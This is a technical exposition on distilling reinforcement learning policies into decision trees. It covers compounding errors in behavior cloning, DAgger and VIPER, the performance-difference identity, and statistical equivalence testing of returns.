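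Suppose a surrogate enters room 2 in 20% of episodes and takes the wrong action at every step there, but makes no mistakes in room 1. In a 200-step episode, the teacher visits the start state once and spends the other 199 steps in room 1, so the surrogate's error rate on the teacher's states is $0.2/200$, or 0.1%. The surrogate loses all 200 points in 20% of its episodes, so its average loss is 40 points, which equals $T^2e$. It agrees with the teacher on 99.9% of the teacher's states but on 80% of the states it reaches itself.

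A surrogate is not necessarily wrong in room 2. Brantley and colleagues simulated this environment 500 times, with episodes of up to 500 steps, each time picking a cloned policy at random from those that were plausible given the recordings. The clones did well on average, but some did very badly, especially when there were few recordings.

Errors can also partly cancel. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before. A wrong symbol makes the later ones wrong too, until another error corrects them. With an error rate of 1%, the model makes 2 mistakes in 200 symbols if it always receives the correct previous symbol. If it uses its own predictions instead, the paper's formula gives about 76 mistakes.

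In other tasks, errors do not compound. When a policy sorts parcels on a conveyor belt, the next parcel is the same whether or not the last one was sorted correctly, so the policy loses at most $Te$ points, or 2 out of 200 at an error rate of 1%. A disagreement can also have no effect on the return. In the Atari version of Pong, the fire button does nothing while the ball is in play, so a surrogate that presses it whenever the teacher presses nothing would have a very low agreement score but the same return as the teacher.

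### DAgger

In the two-room environment, a wrong first action loses only one point if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, because the teacher acts correctly in room 2. The surrogate loses the other 199 points because it acts incorrectly there. This suggests separately measuring how often the surrogate disagrees with the teacher in the states it reaches itself and how many points a single mistake loses if the teacher finishes the episode.

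Let $\hat e$ be the disagreement rate in the surrogate's own states, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost when the teacher acts from then on. Imagine that the surrogate controls the first $t$ steps and the teacher controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the outcome only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most $u$. It takes $T$ such moves to get from an episode run entirely by the teacher to one run entirely by the surrogate, so

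$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;u\,T\,\hat e$$

In the two-room environment, this gives $1 \times 200 \times 0.2 = 40$, the exact loss. Ross and colleagues, who proved the bound, point out that $u$ stays small if the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If it can't, $u$ may be as large as $T$. If one wrong push on a tipping pole lowers the return by 146 points, 1% disagreement over 200 steps gives a bound of 292, again more than the maximum return.

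To keep $\hat e$ low, one has to fit the surrogate to its own states, but those depend on the surrogate, which doesn't exist yet. Ross and colleagues solved this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which works in a loop:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the action the teacher would take in each of those states.
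4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and fit a new tree to the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in a separate test.

If a tree drifts toward the edge of the track in round two, the round-three data include states near the edge, along with the teacher's actions for steering back. Keeping the old data is also important, because a tree fitted only to the latest states could drive badly in the middle of the road, which the next round would have to correct. In early rounds, the teacher can also take some of the actions, so that a poor first tree doesn't fill the dataset with states that later trees will never reach. But Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the teacher acts only in the first round, often works best.

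DAgger suits distillation unusually well because the teacher is a neural network, which can label millions of states with little compute. Providing that many actions would be a burden for a human teacher, such as a driver.

Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss, over the states from all $N$ rounds, of the single policy that fits them best, where the loss is an upper bound on the disagreement rate. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to have a loss of at most $\epsilon_N + O(1/T)$ on the states it reaches itself. After roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one falls short of the teacher's return by no more than $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. This bound grows in proportion to the episode's length instead of its square, provided that $u$ does not grow too.

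This guarantee is weaker for trees than it looks. It assumes unlimited episodes in each round and a strongly convex loss, which rules out counting mismatches. The usual algorithms for growing trees choose one question at a time and may not find the best tree for the data. If even the best small tree disagrees with the teacher in 10% of states, $\epsilon_N$ is at least 0.1 and DAgger cannot reduce it. The guarantee also covers only one of the trees, not necessarily the last, but the version in Kohler and colleagues' study returns the last one.

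That study is the largest comparison of DAgger with behavior cloning on readable policies. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies, roughly 35,000 of them for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. They scored each policy by its average return over 100 episodes, on a scale from a random policy's return to the teacher's. DAgger did better than behavior cloning on the classic control tasks and the robots, even though both methods had the same total number of samples and DAgger had to divide its samples among its rounds. On the Atari games, the best method was a version of DAgger that gives more weight to states where a bad action would greatly reduce the return.

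Kohler and colleagues suggest that behavior cloning probably did worse because it fits the surrogate only to states that the teacher visits. That is plausible, but they compared returns, not agreement, so their results do not show how much of the gap comes from covariate shift. They also pooled 15 kinds of policy, including linear policies, small neural networks and trees of several sizes, so the gap for trees alone could be larger or smaller.

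### Measuring agreement while the surrogate acts

The middle of the DAgger loop is also a way to test a finished surrogate. The surrogate acts, and the teacher's choices go into a log without affecting the episode:

```
for each test episode:
    reset the environment
    until the episode ends:
        a = surrogate's action in the current state
        b = teacher's action in the current state
        log the time step and whether a equals b
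        take action a
```

As in the replay of recorded episodes, a teacher with a memory has to follow each episode from the start.

The log provides three measurements: surrogate-state agreement over all steps, agreement at each time step, and the time to first disagreement. A made-up example shows why all three are useful. Two surrogates, one steady and one fragile, each have an independent 1% chance of disagreeing with the teacher in any state the teacher visits. After its first disagreement, the steady surrogate still agrees with the teacher in 99% of the states it reaches, but the fragile one agrees in only 50%.

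| Time step | Episodes still free of disagreement (both) | Agreement at this step, steady | Agreement at this step, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 | 61% | 99% | 80% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 68% |
| 200 | 13% | 99% | 57% |

The steady and fragile surrogates both have 99% teacher-state agreement and the same distribution of time to first disagreement. But over all 200 steps, surrogate-state agreement is 99% for the steady surrogate and 71% for the fragile one, whose errors compound, as the falling column shows.

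Agreement averaged by time step can be misleading when failed episodes end early. If a wrong push makes the pole fall ten steps later, that episode ends and no longer counts toward the later averages. Agreement can then seem to rise during an episode because only the episodes that went well are left. It helps to publish the number of episodes still running at each step, or to align episodes by their first disagreement and plot agreement at each later step.

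The time to first disagreement should have the same distribution whichever policy acts, so it also provides a useful check on the software. One can compute it from recordings of the teacher and from runs of the surrogate, then compare the two distributions. If they differ by more than sampling error, something is wrong. For example, the teacher may still be sampling its actions at random, or the two programs may scale their inputs differently.

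Researchers who use DAgger already have much of this data. In each round, the current tree visits states that weren't in the data used to fit it, and the teacher labels them. Comparing the tree's actions with those labels before the next fit gives its surrogate-state agreement without collecting more data. The tree chosen at the end still needs testing on new episodes, because picking the best of many scores favors a tree that scored well by chance.

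### Does the teacher's choice mean anything in states it never visits?

A network outputs an action for any input, including states it would never reach. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, object that DAgger's extra data can contain such states, which then influence the tree. If a tree has only a few dozen questions, each one used on these states leaves one fewer to describe what the network normally does.

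They tested this on Pong with two trees of limited size. One came from VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' weighted version of DAgger. The other, from their own method, used only the teacher's states but accounted for how much return each possible action would lose there. Both trees earned similar returns. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the distance between the tree's states and the teacher's was 0.34 for VIPER and 0.09 for their own method. VIPER's tree therefore played well, but differently from the teacher. However, this result comes from three runs on a single game. A version of VIPER restricted to the teacher's states stayed about as close to the teacher as their own tree but averaged −7.6 points, where a perfect score is 21, so leaving out the surrogate's states can also produce a tree that plays badly.

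How strong the objection is depends on what the surrogate is for. If it will replace the network, the states it reaches will occur in use, whether or not the network ever encountered them. To test whether the network acts well in such a state, one can reset a simulator to that state, let the network play on, and record the return. If the network usually recovers, its actions there are worth copying. If it fails as well, agreement with it there is not evidence that the surrogate acts well.

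For a tree meant to explain the network, it makes sense to report agreement separately for the states the tree reaches that are close to the network's recorded states and for those far from all of them. The network's choices in the distant states are part of its behavior, but they may not reflect anything it learned, and readers should not take them as typical. Many networks met bad states early in training, when they still played badly, so a state missing from recordings of the finished network may not be new to it.

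Sometimes only recordings of the teacher remain, and its action in a state outside them cannot be determined, however many recordings there are. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, offer a way to detect such states when a policy moves to a changed environment. They collect other policies that reproduce the recordings just as well as the one in use, and stop the episode as soon as one of these disagrees with it. The first disagreement is a natural place to stop because the teacher could have produced the episode up to that point. The method also needs recordings of the states, though not the actions, that the teacher visits in the new environment. With at most 20 comparison policies, the stop comes too late in an average of 5% of these recorded episodes, however long they are. With trees, this method would mean growing several that fit the recordings equally well and treating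 any state where they disagree as one the data do not cover.

### When the surrogate is too simple to match the teacher

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and behavior cloning often works well in practice. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain this by dividing problems into three regimes, according to whether the surrogate can represent the teacher and which states the teacher visits.

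In the easy regime, the surrogate can represent the teacher exactly, so enough data brings the error rate to zero and leaves no errors to compound. Spencer and colleagues found that common test tasks for imitation learning fall in this regime, and that plain behavior cloning solves them when the model's size is unrestricted. This finding offers little assurance about surrogates with a strict size limit, such as a 31-node tree.

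In the hard regime, the surrogate cannot represent the teacher's policy and reaches states the teacher never visits. In the worst case, loss that grows with the square of the episode length is unavoidable unless one can query the teacher in those states.

Between them is what they call the Goldilocks regime. The surrogate cannot represent the teacher, but the teacher visits every state the surrogate does, if only rarely. Suppose that no state is more than $C$ times as common for the surrogate as for the teacher. Then the surrogate's disagreement rate in its own states is at most $C$ times the rate in the teacher's states. Putting this into the bound with the cost of one mistake gives

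$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\min(T\,C\,u\,e,\;T^2e)$$

With 200 steps, an error rate of 0.1%, $C=5$ and $u=2$, the loss is at most 2 points instead of 40. A deterministic teacher in a predictable environment may follow nearly the same path every time, which makes $C$ infinite for a surrogate that leaves that path. Adding noise to the teacher's actions during recording brings more states into the data.

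Spencer and colleagues also describe a mistake that is easy to make when a surrogate receives the previous action as an input. A human driver who was braking is usually still braking, so a car trained to imitate the driver can learn to brake because it just braked. Suppose the teacher changes its action in only 2% of steps. A tree that always repeats the previous action scores 98% on recorded histories, where its input is the teacher's previous action. When the tree controls the system, its input is its own previous action, so it never changes what it does.

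Other research removes the episode's length from the bound for policies fitted with log loss, which is lower when a policy gives higher probability to the recorded actions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) recount in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that work from 2024 showed this kind of behavior cloning need not suffer from compounding errors if the teacher is among the policies available to the surrogate.

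The deterministic case shows why. Suppose one chooses among $M$ policies, one of which is the teacher, and keeps any that matches all $n$ recorded episodes from start to finish. A policy that disagrees with the teacher somewhere in a share $p$ of episodes passes this test with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not the error rate). With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that passes therefore satisfies

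$$p \le \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

For a million candidate trees, 1,000 recorded episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the surrogate disagrees with the original policy in at most 1.7% of episodes. It therefore loses at most 1.7% of the maximum return, whether an episode lasts 200 steps or 20,000. The quadratic bound is still correct, but it starts from an error rate per step, whereas here each recorded episode tests a complete run, and one wrong step anywhere in it rules out a candidate tree.

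Small trees almost never meet the condition, because no small tree is identical to the network. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when the condition fails, and mention distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as one example. They measure how far a policy's distribution of whole episodes is from the teacher's, and compare the chosen policy with the best one available. When the policy is chosen by log loss, its squared distance can be larger than the best available by a factor that grows with $T$. Other objectives that add up a loss for each step, including those of online methods such as DAgger, can't avoid this either.

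Counting the steps where a tree disagrees with the teacher can lead to choosing the wrong tree. For example, in every 200-step episode, tree X disagrees at exactly one of the teacher's states, while tree Y disagrees at every step in 1% of episodes and nowhere in the rest. X has the lower error rate, 0.5% compared with 1% for Y, but Y reproduces the teacher's whole episode 99% of the time and X never does. If one wrong step can ruin an episode, X might lose all its reward, while Y loses at most 2 points on average.

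DAgger's guarantee is consistent with this result, since it also contains a factor of $T$, multiplied by an error that cannot reach zero. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method comparing whole episodes can remove the factor, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Measuring agreement over whole episodes is much easier than optimizing for it, and the share of episodes with no disagreements would have distinguished X from Y.

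Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*. More data can reduce the error from small samples, and more computation can reduce the error from a poor search, but neither can reduce the error that arises because the surrogate is too simple. Such a surrogate has to make some mistakes, and finding out which ones do the most harm requires running policies in the environment.

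They also question whether the teacher's states are the right ones to concentrate on. The teacher may follow a route that requires more precise control than the surrogate can manage. A robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to get there, so practicing the second half is wasted effort. States on routes that a good surrogate can follow matter more. A small tree might do best by taking a wider path around an obstacle than the network does, even though this reduces its agreement with the network.

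### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, the surrogate almost never matches the policy exactly, so counting every difference as an error makes $e$ about 1 and the quadratic bound useless. The effect of small differences depends on whether they shrink or grow over time. Suppose the surrogate adds a new error of 0.001 at every step. The total error settles at 0.02 if the system reduces existing errors by 5% per step, but if it enlarges them by 5% per step, the first error alone grows to about 17 after 200 steps.

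In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even in systems where disturbances die out both without control and under the teacher's control. Their proof uses two systems that look alike in the recordings. Each system has a teacher that stabilizes it but would destabilize the other. A surrogate that imitates the recordings can therefore make a stable system unstable, because the recordings don't show which system it is in. In their simulations of such a system, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

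The result for stable systems assumes that the surrogate is trained only on recordings, without information about how the system responds to its actions. It also assumes that the surrogate is smooth, meaning that its output changes gradually with the state, and that any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. The result need not hold for a policy that commits to several actions at a time or whose randomness depends on the state. Behavior cloning also works if the recorded episodes are spread widely enough. For systems that are unstable on their own, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some cases no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential growth, whatever kind of policy it produces.

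The result for stable systems applies to a program that computes a torque as a weighted sum of its inputs, because such a program is smooth. It does not apply to a tree with a fixed torque in each leaf, whose output jumps at every boundary, but this does not guarantee that the tree's errors stay small. The stronger result concerns unstable systems, such as a pole that falls over when left alone. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree nevertheless kept its pole up, perhaps partly because the noise they added while recording spread the data over more states.

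## Episode return and the cost of each disagreement

The bounds on compounding errors assume that every disagreement lowers the return as much as the worst one. If we know how much each disagreement lowers the return, we can replace the bounds with an exact formula. We can also use it to explain how two policies can disagree in every state and still earn the same return.

### Adding up the costs

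Suppose the surrogate chooses the action in state $s$ at step $t$, and the teacher then finishes the episode. The expected return from that point is $Q_t^\pi(s,\hat\pi(s))$. If the teacher had also made the choice at step $t$, it would have been $V_t^\pi(s)$. The surrogate's choice therefore costs

$$c_t(s) = V_t^\pi(s) - Q_t^\pi(s,\hat\pi(s))$$

points. The subscript $t$ is needed because these values depend on how many steps remain. The cost is zero wherever the surrogate agrees with a deterministic teacher. The return gap is the sum of the costs at each step, averaged over the states the surrogate reaches:

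$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\hat\pi}\big[c_t(s_t)\big]$$

The proof is short. In state $s_t$, the surrogate's action earns a reward $r_t$ and leads to state $s_{t+1}$, so by the definition of $Q$

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t(s_t)] = \mathbb{E}[V_t^\pi(s_t)] - \mathbb{E}[r_t] - \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}^\pi(s_{t+1})].$$

When we sum this over all steps, the last term at each step cancels the first term at the next, and the value after step $T$ is zero. The sum is therefore the teacher's expected return, $\mathbb{E}[V_1^\pi(s_1)]$, minus the surrogate's expected return.

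This is the performance-difference identity. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for discounted rewards and any two policies, so the teacher doesn't have to be good. Replacing every nonzero cost with the largest possible cost, $u$, gives the earlier bound $uT\hat e$.

The identity combines the surrogate's states with the teacher's values. It also holds with the roles swapped, but then it requires the surrogate's value functions, which usually nobody has estimated. Li and colleagues fitted trees using costs computed from the teacher's values, on states the teacher visited. An exact calculation would have multiplied each state's cost by the ratio of the tree's visit frequency to the teacher's. They dropped this ratio because a large enough tree visits nearly the same states as the teacher. In cart-pole, trees of up to 31 nodes fitted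 this way averaged 199.2 of 200 points, but trees of up to 3 nodes averaged only 17.8. Adding a fixed penalty for every mismatch raised the small trees' average to 175.7, the same as behavior cloning.

One can measure how much return a finished surrogate loses at each disagreement by adding the teacher's Q-values to the log of the surrogate's test episodes. The sum of these losses, the value-weighted disagreement, only reproduces the return gap, but the individual losses show which states the gap comes from.

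### Disagreements that cost nothing or cancel out

A disagreement with zero cost has no effect on the return gap. One example is a disagreement over whether to press the fire button in Pong, which does nothing. Another is a disagreement at the last step of a cart-pole episode, when the controller earns the final point for an upright pole whichever way it pushes. Comparing returns won't reveal these disagreements, though they may still matter to someone who wants to know how the network behaves.

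If the teacher is optimal, no action has a higher Q-value than the one it takes, so no disagreement can increase return. In that case, if the surrogate matches the teacher's return, none of the disagreements that occur when the surrogate runs reduces return. If the teacher is not optimal, some disagreements increase return, and these gains can cancel losses from others.

In a simple example, a warehouse robot turns left or right at a junction, picks up a heavy or a light parcel in that aisle, and hands it over at the exit, with or without scanning it. In the left aisle, a heavy parcel earns 6 points and a light one earns 3. In the right aisle, a heavy parcel earns 9 and a light one earns 2. Scanning earns 4 points, and not scanning earns 1. The teacher turns left, takes the heavy parcel and scans it, for 10 points. It has never learned to handle the right aisle, where it would take the light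 parcel.

| State | Teacher | Surrogate | $V$ | $Q$ of surrogate's action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Left | Right | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Left aisle | Heavy | Light | 10 | 7 | Not visited |
| Right aisle | Light | Heavy | 6 | 13 | −7 |
| Exit | Scan | Don't scan | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The surrogate's costs of 4, −7 and 3 add up to zero, so it earns the same 10 points as the teacher, although the two disagree in all four states. The equal returns also depend on the layout. If the right aisle closes and both robots have to go left, the teacher still earns 10 points but the surrogate earns only 4.

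In Li and colleagues' experiments, the teacher network for Acrobot was clearly not optimal. In this task, a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line and loses a point for every step it takes. The network averaged −102.0, while the best trees averaged −78.6. By the identity, the costs of those trees' disagreements must add up to about −23 points per episode. Another set of trees averaged −105.0, which is close to the network's average, but with this much room for improvement, it could also result from large gains and slightly larger losses.

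Averaging over tasks can hide differences in the same way. Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*, compared running the same robot policies with several passes through the network to refine each action and with a single pass. One policy succeeded in 79.0% of 400 real kitchen trials with several passes and in 78.5% with one. But with several passes it was worse at opening an oven (63% against 73%) and better at closing it (87% against 74%).

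### The VIPER example

Action agreement can rank two surrogates in the wrong order even when the teacher is optimal and no disagreement can offset the return lost to another. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example when they introduced VIPER, their weighted version of DAgger.

In one version of it, an agent starts in the middle of a row of positions numbered from −99 to 99 and has 300 steps. Moving down from position −98 earns 300 points, and reaching position 99 earns 299.5. Either event ends the episode. Moving off the row anywhere else also ends it and earns nothing. The teacher walks left to −98 and moves down. It would also walk left from almost anywhere else, because it has time to get from position 98 to −98.

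One surrogate always moves left and agrees with the teacher in 99 of the 100 states it visits. But at position −98 it moves left instead of down, walks off the end of the row and earns nothing. The other surrogate always moves right and agrees with the teacher in only 1 of the 100 states it visits, yet it earns 299.5 points.

The identity shows why. Each of the first 98 moves to the right loses nothing, because the teacher could still turn round and collect the 300 points. The move from 98 to 99 gives up that chance and lowers the return by half a point. For the surrogate that always moves left, the single disagreement loses all 300 points.

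### VIPER's weight and its bound

VIPER adds these costs to DAgger in a simplified form. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms count mismatches, and they can give some states more weight than others, but the weights have to be set before anyone knows which action the tree will choose. Bastani and colleagues therefore use the cost of the worst possible action:

$$w(s) = V^\pi(s) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

In each round, VIPER draws a training set from the collected states, with probabilities proportional to $w(s)$, and grows a tree on it. In the cart-pole example, the state with the tipping pole has a weight of 146 because a wrong push there loses 146 points. The state with the pole almost upright has a weight of 0, so VIPER never draws it.

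The weight also improves the guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average weighted disagreement of the policy that best fits the data from all $N$ rounds. With high probability, at least one of the policies found along the way satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;T\varepsilon_N+\tilde O(1)$$

where $\tilde O(1)$ is a remainder that, apart from logarithmic factors, does not grow with the episode's length. Each disagreement now counts only as much as its own state's weight, instead of the largest possible cost $u$. DAgger's bound came to 292 points for 200 steps, 1% disagreement and $u = 146$. If all the disagreements fall in states with a weight of at most 2, the main term of VIPER's bound is at most 4.

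Like DAgger's guarantee, this one requires a convex loss, so it does not cover trees, and Bastani and colleagues describe the tree version as a heuristic. It also requires a number of rounds proportional to the square of the product of $T$ and the largest weight. For 200 steps and a largest weight of 146, that is about 850 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds for Pong. The bound is therefore a reason to expect weighting to help, but it does not guarantee how well any particular tree will perform.

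Weighting seemed to help in practice. To earn a perfect 21 points in Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. For 20 points, the figures were 127 and 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason is VIPER's accuracy in critical states, although they did not measure agreement in those states separately.

Their own example shows a weakness in the weight. Moving down is fatal almost everywhere on the row, so every position from −98 to 98 has a weight of 300. Counted this way, always moving left is one serious mistake and always moving right is 99, which again ranks the two surrogates in the wrong order. The paper's comparison is correct because it uses the actual cost of each surrogate's action instead of the weight. Li and colleagues' trees avoid the problem by taking the cost of every action into account.

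### Wrong values and missing goals

All of these measures depend on the teacher's Q-values, which are usually estimates from a neural network. These estimates tend to be least reliable for actions the teacher rarely takes, because it has little experience of the results. This matters here because in every disagreement the surrogate takes an action that the teacher would not. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a version of the identity with an arbitrary function in place of the true Q-values. Errors in the estimates can also add up, so if each estimated cost can be wrong by 0.5 points, the total over 200 steps can be wrong by 100.

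The identity also provides a check on the Q-values. If they are correct, the logged costs add up to the measured return gap, apart from sampling error. If the costs add up to 5 points per episode but the surrogate's return is 30 points below the teacher's, the Q-values are wrong in states that the surrogate reaches. If the simulator allows resets to a chosen state, one can estimate an action's value without the network's Q-values by taking the surrogate's action there, letting the teacher finish the episode, and averaging the return over many runs. This is slow because, if returns have a standard deviation of 40 points, it takes 100 runs to estimate the value of one action in one state with a standard error of 4 points.

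When a training method produces no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action. With two actions, this gives a weight of 0.04 for a 51/49 split and 4.6 for a 99/1 split. These weights measure the network's confidence, not how many points depend on the choice.

Even perfect Q-values measure only what the reward measures. Bastani and colleagues distilled a cart-pole network into a tree, and both the network and the tree earned the maximum of 200 points. They then checked whether these controllers were stable, meaning that the pole settles toward upright, and found that neither was. The reward required only that the pole not fall below a certain height. A third controller, a tree copied from a classical control algorithm, also earned 200 points, and they proved that it was stable for starting states close to upright.

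### Bounding the gap from a tree's leaves

A leaf gives the same action to every state that reaches it, so a tree loses return when states in one leaf need different actions. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, use this to bound the return gap for a tree with a limited number of leaves. They represent each state by the vector of its Q-values and measure the cosine distance between that vector and the average vector of its leaf. The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. With $\epsilon$ for the average distance, $L$ for the number of leaves and $Q_{\max}$ for the length of the longest vector, their bound for a single agent is

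$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\log_2(L+1)-1}}\;Q_{\max}\right)$$

where $J$ is the average reward per step.

Suppose a leaf contains two equally common states, whose Q-values for two actions are (100, 98) and (98, 100). Either action loses 2 points in one of the states, so the average loss is 1 point. The Q-value vectors point in almost the same direction, so $\epsilon$ is only 0.00005, but $Q_{\max}$ is 140. The basic quantity in the bound, $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,Q_{\max}$, is therefore 1.0, which matches the actual loss in this example.

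The rest of the bound is less secure. One step of the proof assumes that the teacher's Q-values are at least as high as the tree's, which can fail unless the teacher is optimal. The factor that depends on $L$ also takes three different forms in the paper. For 31 leaves, it multiplies $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ by 0.5 in the theorem, by 0.17 in the appendix and by 2.4 in the discussion of the experiments. Because the $O$ hides an unknown constant, the bound doesn't give a number of points for any actual tree, but averaging the costs over the surrogate's states does.

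Chen and colleagues' trees did well in some experiments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their 64-node trees grown from 80,000 samples averaged 777 points, compared with 449 for a standard tree algorithm. This advantage disappeared with 800,000 samples, when the averages were 459 and 461. The results table omits the teacher's return, so readers can't tell how large the gap between the teacher and the trees was, or whether the bound predicted it.

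### Testing for return parity

Measured returns vary from episode to episode, so a claim of return parity needs a statistical test. A common mistake is to conclude that the two policies perform equally well because a test found no statistically significant difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that such a result can also come from too few measurements or too much variation. The mistake also occurs in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies on equivalence, 59 of which had claimed equivalence based on a non-significant difference.

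*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives an example in which the performance of two reinforcement learning algorithms did not differ significantly over five training runs each. With ten runs of each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the $p$-value was 0.0037. Someone who concluded after five runs that the algorithms performed equally well would have missed a gap of about 1,600 points.

An equivalence test starts from a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the teacher is better by at least the margin and one of the hypothesis that the surrogate is. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the policies are equivalent within the margin. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus the margin. *How to Do Statistical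 Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter.

Suppose a teacher averages 185 points in cart-pole with a standard deviation of 40, and a surrogate averages 181 with a standard deviation of 45. The margin is 10 points. With 100 episodes for each policy, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{40^2}{100}+\frac{45^2}{100}} = 6.0$$

The difference in return between the teacher and the surrogate is far from significant ($p = 0.51$). But the 90% interval for the teacher's return minus the surrogate's runs from −6 to 14 points, so the surrogate could be worse by more than the margin.

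| Test episodes | Standard error | 90% interval for the teacher's lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per policy | 6.0 | −6.0 to 14.0 | Inconclusive |
| 400 per policy | 3.0 | −1.0 to 9.0 | Equivalent |
| 100 per policy, shared seeds | 2.7 | −0.5 to 8.5 | Equivalent |
| 4,000 per policy | 1.0 | 2.4 to 5.6 | Equivalent, though the teacher is better |

In the last row, the teacher's lead is statistically significant, but it is too small to matter by the standard that the researchers set.

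If the surrogate will replace the teacher, a non-inferiority test is enough. It requires only that the upper end of the interval for the teacher's return minus the surrogate's be below the margin, so a surrogate that beats the teacher by 30 points passes. If the surrogate is meant to explain the teacher, outperforming it counts against the surrogate, so an equivalence test is better. A surrogate can still pass that test while choosing different actions from the teacher, as in the warehouse robot example.

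The margin has to depend on what the surrogate is for, and researchers should set it before they see the results. Otherwise they can always pick one that the surrogate meets. Tomek and colleagues mention a standard from drug testing that compares how much of each of two drugs reaches the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. A ratio makes little sense for returns that can be zero or negative, as in Pong, so a margin in points is usually safer.

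### Shared seeds and separate training runs

The third row of the table assumes that the simulator uses the same random seeds for both policies, so that they face the same 100 starting states and random events. Some episodes are hard for any policy, and taking the difference in return within each pair removes much of this shared variation. The figure of 2.7 assumes that the paired returns have a correlation of 0.8. Once the policies take different actions, the same seed may no longer produce the same events, which lowers the correlation but does not bias the comparison. The test seeds should be different from any used to choose the tree.

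Sujit and colleagues used shared seeds and a margin of 3 percentage points in their simulated tests. Of 36 comparisons, 23 showed equivalence, 6 showed a difference and 7 were inconclusive. In one inconclusive case with 1,000 test sequences, the success rates were 71% and 70%, but this did not establish equivalence because the interval for the difference, −1 to 3 points, reached the margin.

Running more test episodes doesn't show whether the distillation method would do as well in another training run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) estimates that detecting a difference between two algorithms equal to one standard deviation across runs takes about 20 runs of each, and detecting half that difference takes about 100. Few distillation studies use that many runs.

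Failures also make returns very uneven, since a crash cuts an episode short. For this reason, *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) uses a test based on ranks instead of averages to compare episode rewards. Such a test is reasonable for determining which policy usually does better, but return parity concerns the average. Suppose a surrogate beats its teacher by 1 point on 90 seeds and loses by 100 points on the other 10. A rank test for paired data favors the surrogate, even though the surrogate earns 9.1 points less on average. Resampling whole pairs of episodes gives a confidence interval for the average difference without assuming that returns are normally distributed.

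### Ceilings and floors

When both policies earn the maximum score in every test episode, the measured gap and its standard error are both zero, so any equivalence test passes even if the policies differ. In cart-pole with a maximum score of 200, for example, a controller that would drop the pole at step 201 scores the same as one that would never drop it. Fifty perfect episodes are also compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Longer episodes, harder starting positions or random shoves to the cart can bring scores below the maximum and reveal differences.

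A similar problem arises when both policies score near the bottom of the scale. In Sujit and colleagues' kitchen trials, neither version of one robot policy ever put a spoon in a drawer. The interval for the difference was −2.6 to 2.6 points, which is within their margin of 3. Reporting each policy's score alongside the difference helps show when both versions fail at the task.

### The worst episodes

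Two policies with the same expected return can carry different risks. Suppose a teacher earns 180 points in every episode, while a surrogate earns 200 in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Both average 180. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Lazzati and Metelli (2025) discuss in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, distinguishes them by averaging the return over only the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the CVaR is 180 for the teacher and 0 for the surrogate.

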